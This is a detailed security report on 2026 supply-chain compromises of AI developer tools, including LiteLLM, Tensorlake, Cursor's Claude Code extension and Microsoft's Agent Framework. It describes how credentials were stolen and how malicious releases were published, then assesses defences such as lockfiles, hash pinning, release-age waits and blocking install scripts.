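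Credentials stolen in the TanStack campaign may have done the most damage at GitHub. According to GitGuardian, the worm also infected a developer of Nx Console, a VS Code extension. Attackers used the stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of the extension, which led to the theft of GitHub's internal repositories.

Stolen repositories can also provide credentials for further attacks. GitGuardian reports that 32.2% of private repositories contain at least one password, key or other secret. It also warns that thieves could search private code for vulnerabilities that outside researchers have had no chance to find. Grafana and OpenAI said they had replaced the credentials in the repositories that attackers reached. In its advisory, Mistral told users of its packages to replace their credentials but did not mention replacing its own.

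## The second LiteLLM compromise, October 2026

On 21 October 2026, almost seven months after the first attack on LiteLLM, an attacker published another malicious version of the package, 1.107.0. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after the March attack, and the new process signed the malicious version with a genuine signature. The attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May and never revoked. The attacker then stole the GitHub login tokens of three LiteLLM engineers and used them to change the release workflow, approve the release and delete the records.

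### From a forgotten key to an owner's account

On 27 May, a configuration file containing a master key was added to one of LiteLLM's public GitHub repositories, according to Wang. The key gave access to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that work on code. LiteLLM soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation. It revoked the other keys but missed the master key.

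Overwriting a file on GitHub does not make a leaked key safe, and this key still worked 136 days later. Someone may have copied it before the file was overwritten, and GitHub can keep the old version available at its own address. LiteLLM's account of the attack links to that version.

The platform's agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code as pull requests, so the platform needed a GitHub credential. LiteLLM had given it a bearer token from the GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line program. GitHub issues this token when an engineer logs in to the program, which can then act in the engineer's name. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, who could change every repository and the rules that protected them. A separate account with permission only to open pull requests would have been enough.

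On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Wang explains that it exempts GitHub CLI tokens because their owners have already passed the second-factor check at login.

The attacker used the token the same day, at 22:11 UTC, to add code to temporary branches of two repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). This started CI workflows that sent the attacker any secrets the repositories made available to CI. A few minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of both runs.

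The attacker used the workflows to obtain GitHub CLI tokens belonging to two more engineers, both of whom had maintainer rights, and credentials for several other internal systems. LiteLLM had lost its PyPI token in much the same way in March, through a CI job.

### LiteLLM's first explanation and tokens in logs

On the day of the malicious release, LiteLLM published an initial explanation that turned out to be partly wrong. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM said it had found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name in an internal copy of its gateway that was reachable from the public internet. It suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched software flaw and then copied the engineers' GitHub tokens from the gateway's logs.

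It was reasonable to suspect a flaw in the gateway, since researchers had found several serious ones that year. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes one that let any user, even with read-only access, take over the gateway. There is no evidence that the attacker used that flaw.

Two days later, Wang replaced this explanation with one based on the leaked master key. In the revised account, the owner's token came from the Agent Platform's configuration and the other two came from CI, so none came from logs. The unexpected user account may have resulted from the break-in, because the attacker had also used stolen credentials on other internal systems. LiteLLM left its first explanation online with a note that parts of it were inaccurate.

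The revised account is more believable because it identifies the file, the key and the dates, and because it is more embarrassing for LiteLLM, which had known about the leaked key and failed to revoke it. But it is still the company's own account, and the news reports of the master key rely on it.

Tokens can leak through a gateway's logs, although this probably played no part in the attack. LiteLLM said it had seen the coding agent Claude Code put a user's GitHub CLI token into a response body, the content of a reply. A gateway that records response bodies will then store the token in its logs.

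This could happen during ordinary work. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to open a pull request, and GitHub refuses the first attempt. The agent checks the login on her laptop, and the output includes her token. The agent sends the output to the language model, which replies with a new command that contains the token. Both messages pass through the company's gateway, which logs them. The engineer may never have seen the token, but anyone who can read the logs can now use GitHub in her name.

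The gateway had leaked credentials into its logs before. In March, LiteLLM reported that a fault in its guardrail logging could record API keys in readable form. Guardrails check requests and responses. Administrators could see the keys in the gateway's spending logs, and so could anyone with access to a connected monitoring system. Companies often give more people access to logs than to passwords, because engineers need logs to investigate faults.

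### How the attacker got past the release safeguards

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Normally, an authorized engineer started each release, and a special account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office had to approve it.

The attacker first tried to change the release repository so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. The attempt failed because of branch protection, GitHub rules that limit who may change an important branch and whose approval they need. LiteLLM allowed very few people to approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change directly. The Hacker News dates this to between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the middle of the night in California.

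The new source was a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen that the real one, BerriAI/litellm, does not have. LiteLLM's release workflow built, signed and published the malicious code from that repository. As at TanStack, trusted publishing and a genuine signature gave no protection, because the malicious release came from the approved workflow.

The attacker had not changed the code for version 1.107.0 in LiteLLM's real repository, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. But Help Net Security reports that the Docker image's build records named the repository with the hyphen, so a program that compared this name with the expected one could have rejected the image.

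The attacker still needed approval for the release. LiteLLM had relaxed the office-laptop rule earlier that week to send bug fixes to customers more often. Any two engineers could now release a new version, one by starting the process and the other by approving it. The attacker did both with two stolen tokens. According to IT-Administrator, the attacker then used the third engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

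The attack would probably have succeeded even if the rule had not been relaxed. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-laptop rule as well. LiteLLM believes the attacker used separate identities to leave fewer suspicious entries in the audit log. Switching off branch protection must have looked suspicious too, but LiteLLM did not discover the attack until after the release.

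### Why two approvals did not mean two people

Companies require a second approval so that no one can publish a release alone. But GitHub checks only that each request carries a valid token, so an attacker with two engineers' tokens can both request and approve a release.

A second approval still helps if the two tokens are hard to steal together. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of stealing any given engineer's token. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two particular tokens is 1 in 400. If the same CI system can access both tokens, anyone who breaks into it gets both, and the chance is back to 1 in 20. At LiteLLM, the attacker stole both engineers' tokens in a single operation on 10 October.

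The approval rule also has to apply to the people who can change it. At LiteLLM, one owner's token was enough to turn off the protections on the release repository. Approvals would be harder to fake if they required a hardware-bound key, which an attacker could not copy, but an owner's token must not be enough to remove that requirement either.

### The exposure window

The malicious release was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and on Docker Hub, the main public store of Docker images, for 2 hours and 34 minutes. The table combines times from The Hacker News, Wang and IT-Administrator.

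| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting the workflow records |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious releases |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
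| About 13:51 | The malicious images are no longer available from GitHub's own image store |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the images on Docker Hub |

Machluf found and reported the attack in 27 minutes, but LiteLLM learned of it most of an hour later, just before six in the morning in California. The Docker images stayed up longest because LiteLLM had to wake the employees who could remove them. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) came out at 13:41, so some users saw the public warning before the last images were removed.

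The attacker had also moved general labels such as "latest" to the malicious image, so a company that always ran the latest image could have installed the malware without choosing version 1.107.0.

The cloud security company Wiz estimated that the malicious release was downloaded about 49,000 times from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in the time the release was available. The malicious version therefore made up about a fifth of downloads, compared with nearly half in March. The share may have fallen because more users pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, but the two counts come from different organizations and may not be strictly comparable. Neither count measures how many companies the malware reached, because one build server can download the same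 version many times.

### What the malware looked for

As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The attacker had prepared seven builds of the package to cover macOS, Linux and Windows. Besides stealing credentials, the malware could download and run further programs.

According to Help Net Security, it looked for:

- credentials for the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, and for Docker and Kubernetes
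- Git logins, SSH keys and the keys people use to sign or encrypt files
- saved browser passwords, cookies, and browser and command histories
- the login files of the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor
- the model-provider credentials and settings stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database.

The database could be the most valuable find, because it may hold keys for several model providers at once.

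This attacker seems to have wanted access to AI models in particular. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker mainly searched for model API keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models they gave access to, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites The Record. Wiz connected this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's cloud account at the victim's expense. A company that replaced its Amazon keys the next day could already have incurred charges for someone else's use.

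The Hacker News described the attacker as unknown. The attacker's interest in models distinguishes this compromise from TeamPCP's March campaign, which reached LiteLLM through other developer tools, but that difference is weak evidence about who was responsible.

LiteLLM said that all earlier versions were safe and that customers who used its private enterprise release were not affected.

Uninstalling the package with pip would run the malware again, because pip is a Python program. IT-Administrator relays LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files without starting Python, stop the malware's background process, and preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2. As in March, users also had to replace their credentials.

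### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM first locked its public registries to prevent further publishing. When it suspected that the attacker controlled GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached. It had revoked only some of the exposed keys in May, so this time it assumed that the attacker had every company credential and began revoking all of them, including those for outside suppliers.

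On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images. By 15 November, it had stopped using a stored signing key. Its workflow now gets a short-lived certificate for each signature, which leaves no permanent key to steal. This change would not have prevented the October attack, because LiteLLM's own workflow signed the malicious images.

LiteLLM also announced a private registry for fixes to its most severe software flaws. Organizations that use it will get these fixes before LiteLLM publishes them, because attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw. The registry addresses the kind of break-in LiteLLM first suspected in October, but it would not have stopped an attacker who already had a working master key.

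## Tensorlake, Cursor and Microsoft's Agent Framework, October and November 2026

Between 8 October and 17 November 2026, attackers spread malware through three products for people who build software with AI. They tampered with the npm package of Tensorlake, a cloud service for running AI agents, and with the Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. They also put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google had warned in September that TeamPCP was collecting credentials for AI tools and selling them to other criminals. No evidence ties TeamPCP itself to these attacks.

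### Tensorlake's malware ran outside the sandbox

Tensorlake runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolated cloud environments called sandboxes, where faulty or hostile code can do little harm. Developers install Tensorlake's npm package to use the service from JavaScript programs.

Version 0.5.144 of that package had an install script that started a credential-stealing worm. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that Tensorlake's sandboxes made no difference because a sandbox confines only the code run inside it. Developers install the package on their own laptops, application servers or CI machines, so the worm ran there, alongside the cloud keys and publishing tokens, without breaking into the sandboxes.

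The malicious files had been in Tensorlake's public source code for about a day before the release. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), citing StepSecurity, someone added them to the main branch under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. The project's own release workflow then published them to npm. Reading the project's repository would have been enough to find the files, unlike in the LiteLLM attack two weeks later, when the real repository would have revealed nothing, but apparently nobody spotted them in time.

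Researchers detected the malicious release about 11 minutes after publication, and npm then removed it. The package is downloaded about 12,000 times a week, or roughly 13 times every 11 minutes, so the worm probably reached few machines directly.

The worm resembled ChainDrop, a descendant of the Shai-Hulud worms that had infected hundreds of npm packages in August. Unit 42 had found ChainDrop running in ten environments and identified 453 public GitHub repositories that matched the way it stored stolen data. Like the TanStack malware, the Tensorlake version hid in the settings of coding tools and could retaliate if the victim revoked a GitHub token.

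The worm found its server's address by reading a contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain, so the operators could move to a new server without publishing another package. It also copied the files that tell coding agents such as Claude and Cursor how to connect to outside services. These files can contain keys for those services.

### From a Fireworks AI key to Cursor's marketplace

The Cursor attack began at Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs and trains AI models for Cursor and other companies. Fireworks suffered two breaches in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and that the attackers had stolen customers' secrets and billing information. On 24 October, an attacker reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider and took more customer data. It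 is unclear which breach exposed Cursor's key.

Cursor published its detailed account on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarizes most of the chain:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It could read, but not change, a storage area that the two companies shared.
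2. The attacker copied records of coding sessions from that area. Some contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed.
3. With those credentials, the attacker got into online services that Cursor used internally. These held archived source code, customer support data, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. The attacker obtained an internal credential that could publish to Cursor's extension marketplace.
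5. On 29 October, the attacker used it to put altered copies of the Claude Code extension in the cache that supplies the marketplace's downloads.

Cursor had noticed the intrusion before the last step. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor revoked the Fireworks key, rotated the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services, but that the attacker already had the publishing credential. The rotation evidently missed that credential, much as Grafana had missed a token in May.

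### Credentials left in coding sessions

Like the LiteLLM gateway's logs, records of coding sessions can collect credentials. An agent may read a settings file that contains a database password, or a user may paste in a key while asking the agent to fix a failed connection. Because session records are useful for training, an AI company may keep them longer than logs and share them with suppliers.

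Cursor's exposed records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of training. Most dated from 2025, so some of the credentials the attacker used may have been many months old. Cursor said the records concerned fewer than 0.05% of its users and the exposed credentials fewer than 0.01% of its customers. These small shares are not reassuring, because the attacker needed only a few credentials for Cursor's own tools. Those probably came from Cursor employees' sessions, although Cursor's published account does not make this clear.

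Other Fireworks customers lost data. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the attackers took AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Most of the transcripts lacked names and workspace numbers, but they included everything the users had typed. Removing names or deleting the chats would not disable any passwords in the text. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data at Uber without setting off the company's alerts.

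The security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI developer platforms that reported incidents in October and early November. It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz also followed two stolen keys, each of which was tested within 30 minutes of the theft but not used heavily for days. Starting on the fourth day, one key was used to send about 800,000 requests to AI models over 30 hours. The other was used after a week to send about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. At list prices, the two victims' combined bill would have exceeded $100,000.

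### Why the backdoor mostly failed

The altered extension was available from 09:27 to 20:35 UTC on 29 October, as versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's estimate that "at most 5,000 users" requested the affected versions and may have received the malware. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* presented this upper limit on exposure as the number of installations.

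The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the engineer never opened Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), it added the attacker's SSH key to the keys the user's account accepted, then opened a tunnel to the attacker's server so that the attacker could log in to the machine. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Calum Hall of Phorion, the security company that analyzed the extension, said the attacker could use this list to decide which machines to go after first.

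The attacker could log in only if the machine's SSH service was running. Turning it on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows machines. The Mac version also had a bug. It checked whether remote login was off without the rights needed for that check, received an error and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. The backdoor could still work if the owner had already enabled remote login.

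Even where the login failed, the malware left the attacker's key and a program that ran at startup, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Uninstalling the extension did not remove them. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, which cut off the tunnel, and advised users to isolate affected machines and replace their credentials.

The attacker could have done more damage with a simpler program. Like a malicious package, an extension can read many of the engineer's credentials without administrator rights. Paz's *CursorJacking* describes research by the security company LayerX, which found that any extension could read the API keys and session tokens that Cursor stored on the machine. Cursor replied that users were responsible for deciding which extensions to trust. That is a weak answer to this attack, because the users had chosen a genuine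 Anthropic extension and Cursor's marketplace replaced it.

### Whose systems the attackers breached

The extension carried Anthropic's name, but according to the companies' statements, the attackers broke into Fireworks and Cursor.

| Organization | Breached? | Whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Yes. Attackers took customers' secrets, billing information and datasets | Fireworks |
| Cursor | Yes. Attackers reached internal services and the marketplace cache, but not the production environment, the Cursor app, customers' code repositories or other extensions | Cursor |
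| Anthropic | No breach of its systems or employees' laptops | Anthropic |
| Microsoft's VS Code marketplace | No. It never carried the malicious versions | Microsoft |
| Open VSX, an independent extension marketplace | No | Cursor |

Phorion first reported finding the malicious version on Open VSX, which the Eclipse Foundation runs. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed reports that Open VSX had been compromised. The confusion is understandable because Cursor relies on Open VSX for its extensions. Cursor's later account is more convincing because the company specified that the attacker made the change in Cursor's own cache.

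It is less clear when the attacker lost access to Cursor's systems. By 30 October, Cursor had reopened the marketplace "after confirming there is no further risk", but it later dated the last malicious activity to 1 November.

### Why a lockfile does not cover an editor extension

A lockfile covers only the packages a software project uses, and an engineer can see in the project's history when one of them changed. But an editor extension is part of the engineer's own setup. Editors based on VS Code normally install new versions of extensions automatically, so a malicious update can arrive while the engineer is working on something else, and no file in the project records it.

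Suppose Ines locks every dependency of her website to a known version and hash, but has the Claude Code extension installed in Cursor. On 29 October, Cursor updates the extension to the malicious version. Her lockfile is unchanged and every package in it is clean, but malicious code is now running on her laptop with access to the project. Her company won't find the malicious version by searching its lockfiles, so it has to check the extensions on each machine.

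Pinning the extension to a specific version might not have been enough either. The attacker put altered files in the cache under the name of Anthropic's real extension, so a machine that requested one of the two affected versions could have received the malware. Checking the files against a hash of a clean copy would have revealed the change. Sharma pointed out that checking the publisher's name does not help when the publisher is real, and suggested monitoring what extensions do. A coding extension that adds SSH keys, for example, has no obvious reason to do so.

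### Two malicious releases of Agent Framework

On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework on PyPI. As in both LiteLLM attacks, a startup file ran the malware whenever Python started. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, the second version's startup file was 23 bytes long. It loaded a larger program that searched for credentials in the background. The framework still worked because the malicious versions also installed Microsoft's genuine core package.

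PyPI quarantined the first version, 1.26.1, after 31 minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that the attacker published 1.26.2 two minutes later and that PyPI removed it after about eight minutes. In 1.26.2, the attacker restored Microsoft's original startup code and moved the malware to separate files, which made the change harder to spot.

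PyPI's quarantine had blocked the release, but the attacker could still publish another. A company that blocked only version 1.26.1 after the first warning could have installed 1.26.2. Version 1.26.0 was clean, and a project whose lockfile pinned it would not have picked up either malicious release. IT-Administrator's remark that lockfiles would have given no protection is therefore wrong for existing projects, although a new project would have had no earlier version locked.

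TechRadar used the package's usual download rate to estimate about 150 downloads. The two versions were available for about 39 minutes in total, which at that rate gives closer to 190. Neither figure is a count of infected machines.

Microsoft has not publicly explained how the attacker got permission to publish. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had made some repositories private while investigating malicious content. Researchers suspected that the attacker had taken over an account with publishing rights. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, which also cites The Register, attributes the attack to unauthorized access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organization. Such access would explain why Microsoft closed repositories, but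 the article is a poor source for this claim because its headline blames Chinese hackers who, according to its text, attacked a university server.

At the end of November, the framework's repository was still closed and Microsoft could not say when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. Microsoft advised anyone who had installed a malicious version to rebuild the environment and replace every credential available to it.

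### Malware that asks for new tokens

The Agent Framework malware copied stored credentials and also tried to obtain new ones. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, lets a company give a machine its own identity. Programs on that machine can use this identity instead of a password to request short-lived tokens. As with trusted publishing, there is no permanent key to steal, but malware on the machine can request tokens too.

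Both malicious versions tried to get tokens from Azure and from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for building software. Version 1.26.2 also requested OIDC tokens from GitHub Actions. StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service had issued a token, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*.

Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request cloud tokens "is itself a credential". On this view, anyone who can run code on the build system has whatever access it can request. Replacing its stored passwords and keys does not remove that access, which does not depend on them. An affected company also has to remove the malware and review what the build system is allowed to request. StepSecurity added that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity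 tokens already issued.

A copied key works from anywhere until someone revokes it, whereas malware can request new tokens only while it is running on the build system. Many build servers last for a single job, after which the attacker keeps only the tokens already obtained, and those soon expire. But if the malicious package stays among the project's dependencies, the next job will run it again and it can request more tokens.

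An attacker can also use a short-lived token to gain lasting access. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes a case Google investigated. It began in August 2025, when a company employee's code editor updated a plugin for the developer tool Nx and ran malware that stole a GitHub token. Two days later, attackers used the token to extract an automated account's credentials from the company's build system. Amazon's cloud accepted identity tokens from the company's GitHub workflows, so the attackers could use that account to obtain temporary Amazon credentials.

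Those temporary credentials gave the attackers the permissions of the company's build system, including the ability to create new roles. Google called the build system's role "overly permissive". The attackers used it to create another role with full administrator rights, having gone from a stolen GitHub token to control of the company's Amazon account in less than 72 hours. They then copied files and destroyed production systems.

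## Defences that keep a malicious release from being installed

Most of the malicious releases in these attacks were public for only a few hours, and they harmed the people whose machines installed them then. A company can keep to versions it already has, wait before accepting new ones, or stop packages from running code during installation. It can also check where a release came from and what is in it. Each control would have stopped some of the 2026 attacks and missed others.

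### Lockfiles and hashes

A lockfile protects a project between updates. LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because it pinned its dependencies. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so somebody has to update the project, and a malicious release can get in during any update. A lockfile does nothing for a new project, which has no earlier versions recorded.

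Python's standard package installer, pip, gained the ability to install from a standard lockfile format only in version 26.1, released in spring 2026, and the feature is still experimental. Until then, only uv, a newer package manager, could do this, according to InfoQ (2026).

On PyPI, pinning a hash protects a project better than pinning a version number. A release can have several files, for example for different types of computer, and PyPI used to let projects add files long after the release came out. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old version that many projects had pinned by number. A hash would have exposed the new file. PyPI closed most of this gap by rejecting files added more than 14 days after a release. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that PyPI knew of no one who had exploited the gap. The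 change inconveniences few projects. Help Net Security's *PyPI hardens package security with new upload restrictions* (2026) reports that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

After an attack, companies search their lockfiles for the malicious version, but the search can miss it without raising an error. The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm, writes lockfiles in two parts. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* warns that a scanner that reads only the first part will report no dependencies and no vulnerabilities.

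### Pinning CI actions

Workflows need to pin the actions they use to a commit hash too. Help Net Security traces the March compromises of both LiteLLM and telnyx to a movable reference to Trivy's action. A commit hash would have kept the workflow on the old code. Pinning again adds maintenance, since somebody has to replace the hash to get a fix.

Pinning an action to a hash doesn't lock the versions of what the action downloads, so a workflow that pinned Trivy's main action could still have run malware if it downloaded a new copy of the companion component or the scanner.

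A hash is still necessary here even with a waiting period for new versions, because the attackers repointed version labels that were months old. A rule based on a version's age would not have treated them as new.

### Waiting before installing

A company that sets a minimum release age relies on other people to find malware before the wait is over. This is usually reasonable, because most malware on PyPI is removed within hours of upload, according to *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"*.

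Support for the setting spread quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, reviewed sixteen weeks of package-manager news and found that more tools had added it than any other feature. The defaults still differ a good deal:

| Package manager | Code that dependencies run during installation | Minimum release age |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skipped unless the project has approved it | Off by default |
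| pnpm 11 and 12 | Installation fails unless the project has approved it | One day |
| Yarn, recent versions | Off by default | Three days |
| pip 26.1 and uv | Source distributions can run build code; wheels normally run none | Off by default |

The npm entry for release age comes from the technology blogger Robert, who notes that npm has offered the setting since February 2026. Kochan lists pnpm's defaults in *pnpm 11.0* and says in *pnpm 12.0* (2026) that version 12 keeps version 11's settings. The Yarn defaults come from University of Cambridge guidance, which recommends Yarn because of them. For Python, pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes the wait as an option that users can set for one command or a whole machine.

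The one-day wait in pnpm does not always block newer releases. According to *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, if pnpm selects a release that is too new, it adds the release to a list of exceptions and installs it anyway. If a company sets the minimum age itself, pnpm instead prompts the developer for approval or, on a build server, stops the installation. The same version began checking lockfiles against the minimum age, so a colleague's lockfile can no longer bring in a release that is too new unnoticed.

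A setting can also have no effect. Nesbitt mentions an old version of pnpm that ignored the minimum release age, a problem found in the post-mortem of an attack on Nx. He says that npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they don't recognize a setting, but this is only partly right for npm, which by default still only warns about unknown entries in its settings file, according to its changelog. A company should therefore test the setting on each kind of machine by trying to install a release published that morning.

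### What different waits would have covered

A waiting period fully protects against a malicious release if the registry removes it before it reaches the required age. In the table, "Partly" means the release was still available after an hour.

| Malicious release | Exposure window | One hour | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March, PyPI | 2 h 32 min | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Axios | About 3 h | Partly | Yes | Yes |
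| TanStack | Several hours | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, npm | 3 h 8 min | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, PyPI | About 3 h | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tensorlake | Detected after 11 min, then removed | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October, PyPI | 1 h 44 min | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code extension, Cursor | 11 h 8 min | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Agent Framework 1.26.1 | 31 min | Yes | Yes | Yes |
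| Agent Framework 1.26.2 | About 8 min | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One day would have been enough in every case. The entry for Cursor is hypothetical, because a package manager's setting does not apply to editor extensions.

With a wait of even one hour before installing new releases, engineers could have installed the March version of LiteLLM only during the last 92 of the 152 minutes it was available. If downloads were steady, the wait would have prevented about 40% of downloads of that version and about 58% of downloads of the October version, which PyPI removed sooner.

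Clubic's *GitHub prend des mesures pour éviter que les pires cyberattaques* reports that GitHub reviewed a longer list of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, repeatedly found the same pattern, and reached a similar conclusion. In several well-known cases, including Axios, the registry removed the malicious versions within hours. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its service that proposes dependency updates.

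Both lists are biased because they contain only attacks that somebody discovered. Suppose attackers publish 100 malicious releases in a month. Researchers find 90 of them within a day, and the other 10 go undetected for half a year. A table made at the end of the month would show that a one-day wait stops every known attack, when it would actually stop only 90 of the 100. The missing 10 could also be the most harmful, since the attackers would have had months to use what they stole.

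A longer wait does little to stop such releases. Malware that does nothing for its first ten days will outlast a one-week wait unless somebody reads the code. According to Clubic, GitHub's list of threats that waiting can't stop includes dormant backdoors, maintainers who sabotage their own packages and compromised build systems. TanStack's build system was compromised too, but the malware was conspicuous enough that a researcher reported it within half an hour.

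Waiting also disrupts routine work. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a build that failed because pnpm rejected a release of caniuse-lite that was about four and a half hours old. New versions of this package come out almost daily. The project didn't use caniuse-lite directly, so the developer first had to find out which dependency had brought it in.

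### Urgent fixes, and what happens if everybody waits

A minimum release age delays every release, including security fixes. With a one-week wait, a company stays exposed to a known flaw for a week after the fix comes out. That is a long time if attackers can use AI agents to work out from the fix how to exploit the flaw, as LiteLLM has warned they can.

Most tools let security fixes skip the waiting period. GitHub says Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately. Nesbitt found that Renovate, a similar service, and Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, can also lift the wait when somebody publishes a security advisory. pnpm's repair command exempts the fixed version, whereas npm only warns that the wait is blocking a fix.

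These exceptions depend on an advisory, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the fix waits with everything else. The same requirement means an attacker can't skip the wait just by calling a malicious release urgent, and would also have to get a false advisory accepted. With exceptions in place, the delay to security fixes is a weak argument against a one-day wait but a more serious one against a one-week wait.

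The other worry is that if everybody waits, nobody will be left to notice the malware. When pnpm made its one-day wait the default, programmers debated whether a grace period would help detection (InfoQ, 2026). The March attack on LiteLLM gives the worry some support, because the first report to PyPI came from engineers at FutureSearch who had installed the release without a waiting period and traced a crash to it.

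Security researchers reported the malicious releases of TanStack and Tensorlake, as well as LiteLLM's in October, without relying on a victim to discover them. Several companies scan new packages as a business.

Since June 2026, the website software WordPress has held back every new plugin release from all users for six hours while AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes, according to Help Net Security's *WordPress adds automated security checks to block risky plugin releases* (2026). On 28 July the automated review detected a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 active installations, and WordPress never distributed that release through its update system. This shows that a universal wait can work if somebody inspects the releases during it, though one success is limited evidence. npm has no mandatory scan of this kind, and npm and pip users who keep the default settings will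 continue to install new releases without a wait.

### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 skips unapproved install scripts and continues the installation, which the company Socket calls a "soft skip". The installation appears to succeed, but a package that needed its script may fail later. The developer can then approve the package. According to GitHub, npm records the approval in the project's own files, so colleagues share it.

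Earlier versions of npm compiled certain packages automatically, even if they listed no install script, and Socket reports that attackers used this in several waves of a worm called Miasma. Version 12 also blocks these builds unless the project approves them. By default, it no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses, so it would not have fetched the TanStack malware, which arrived through an optional dependency at a GitHub address.

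The new defaults would also have stopped the Axios and Tensorlake malware, which ran from install scripts. They would not have stopped the two attacks on LiteLLM or those on Mistral's Python library and Microsoft's Agent Framework, because that malware ran at import or whenever Python started.

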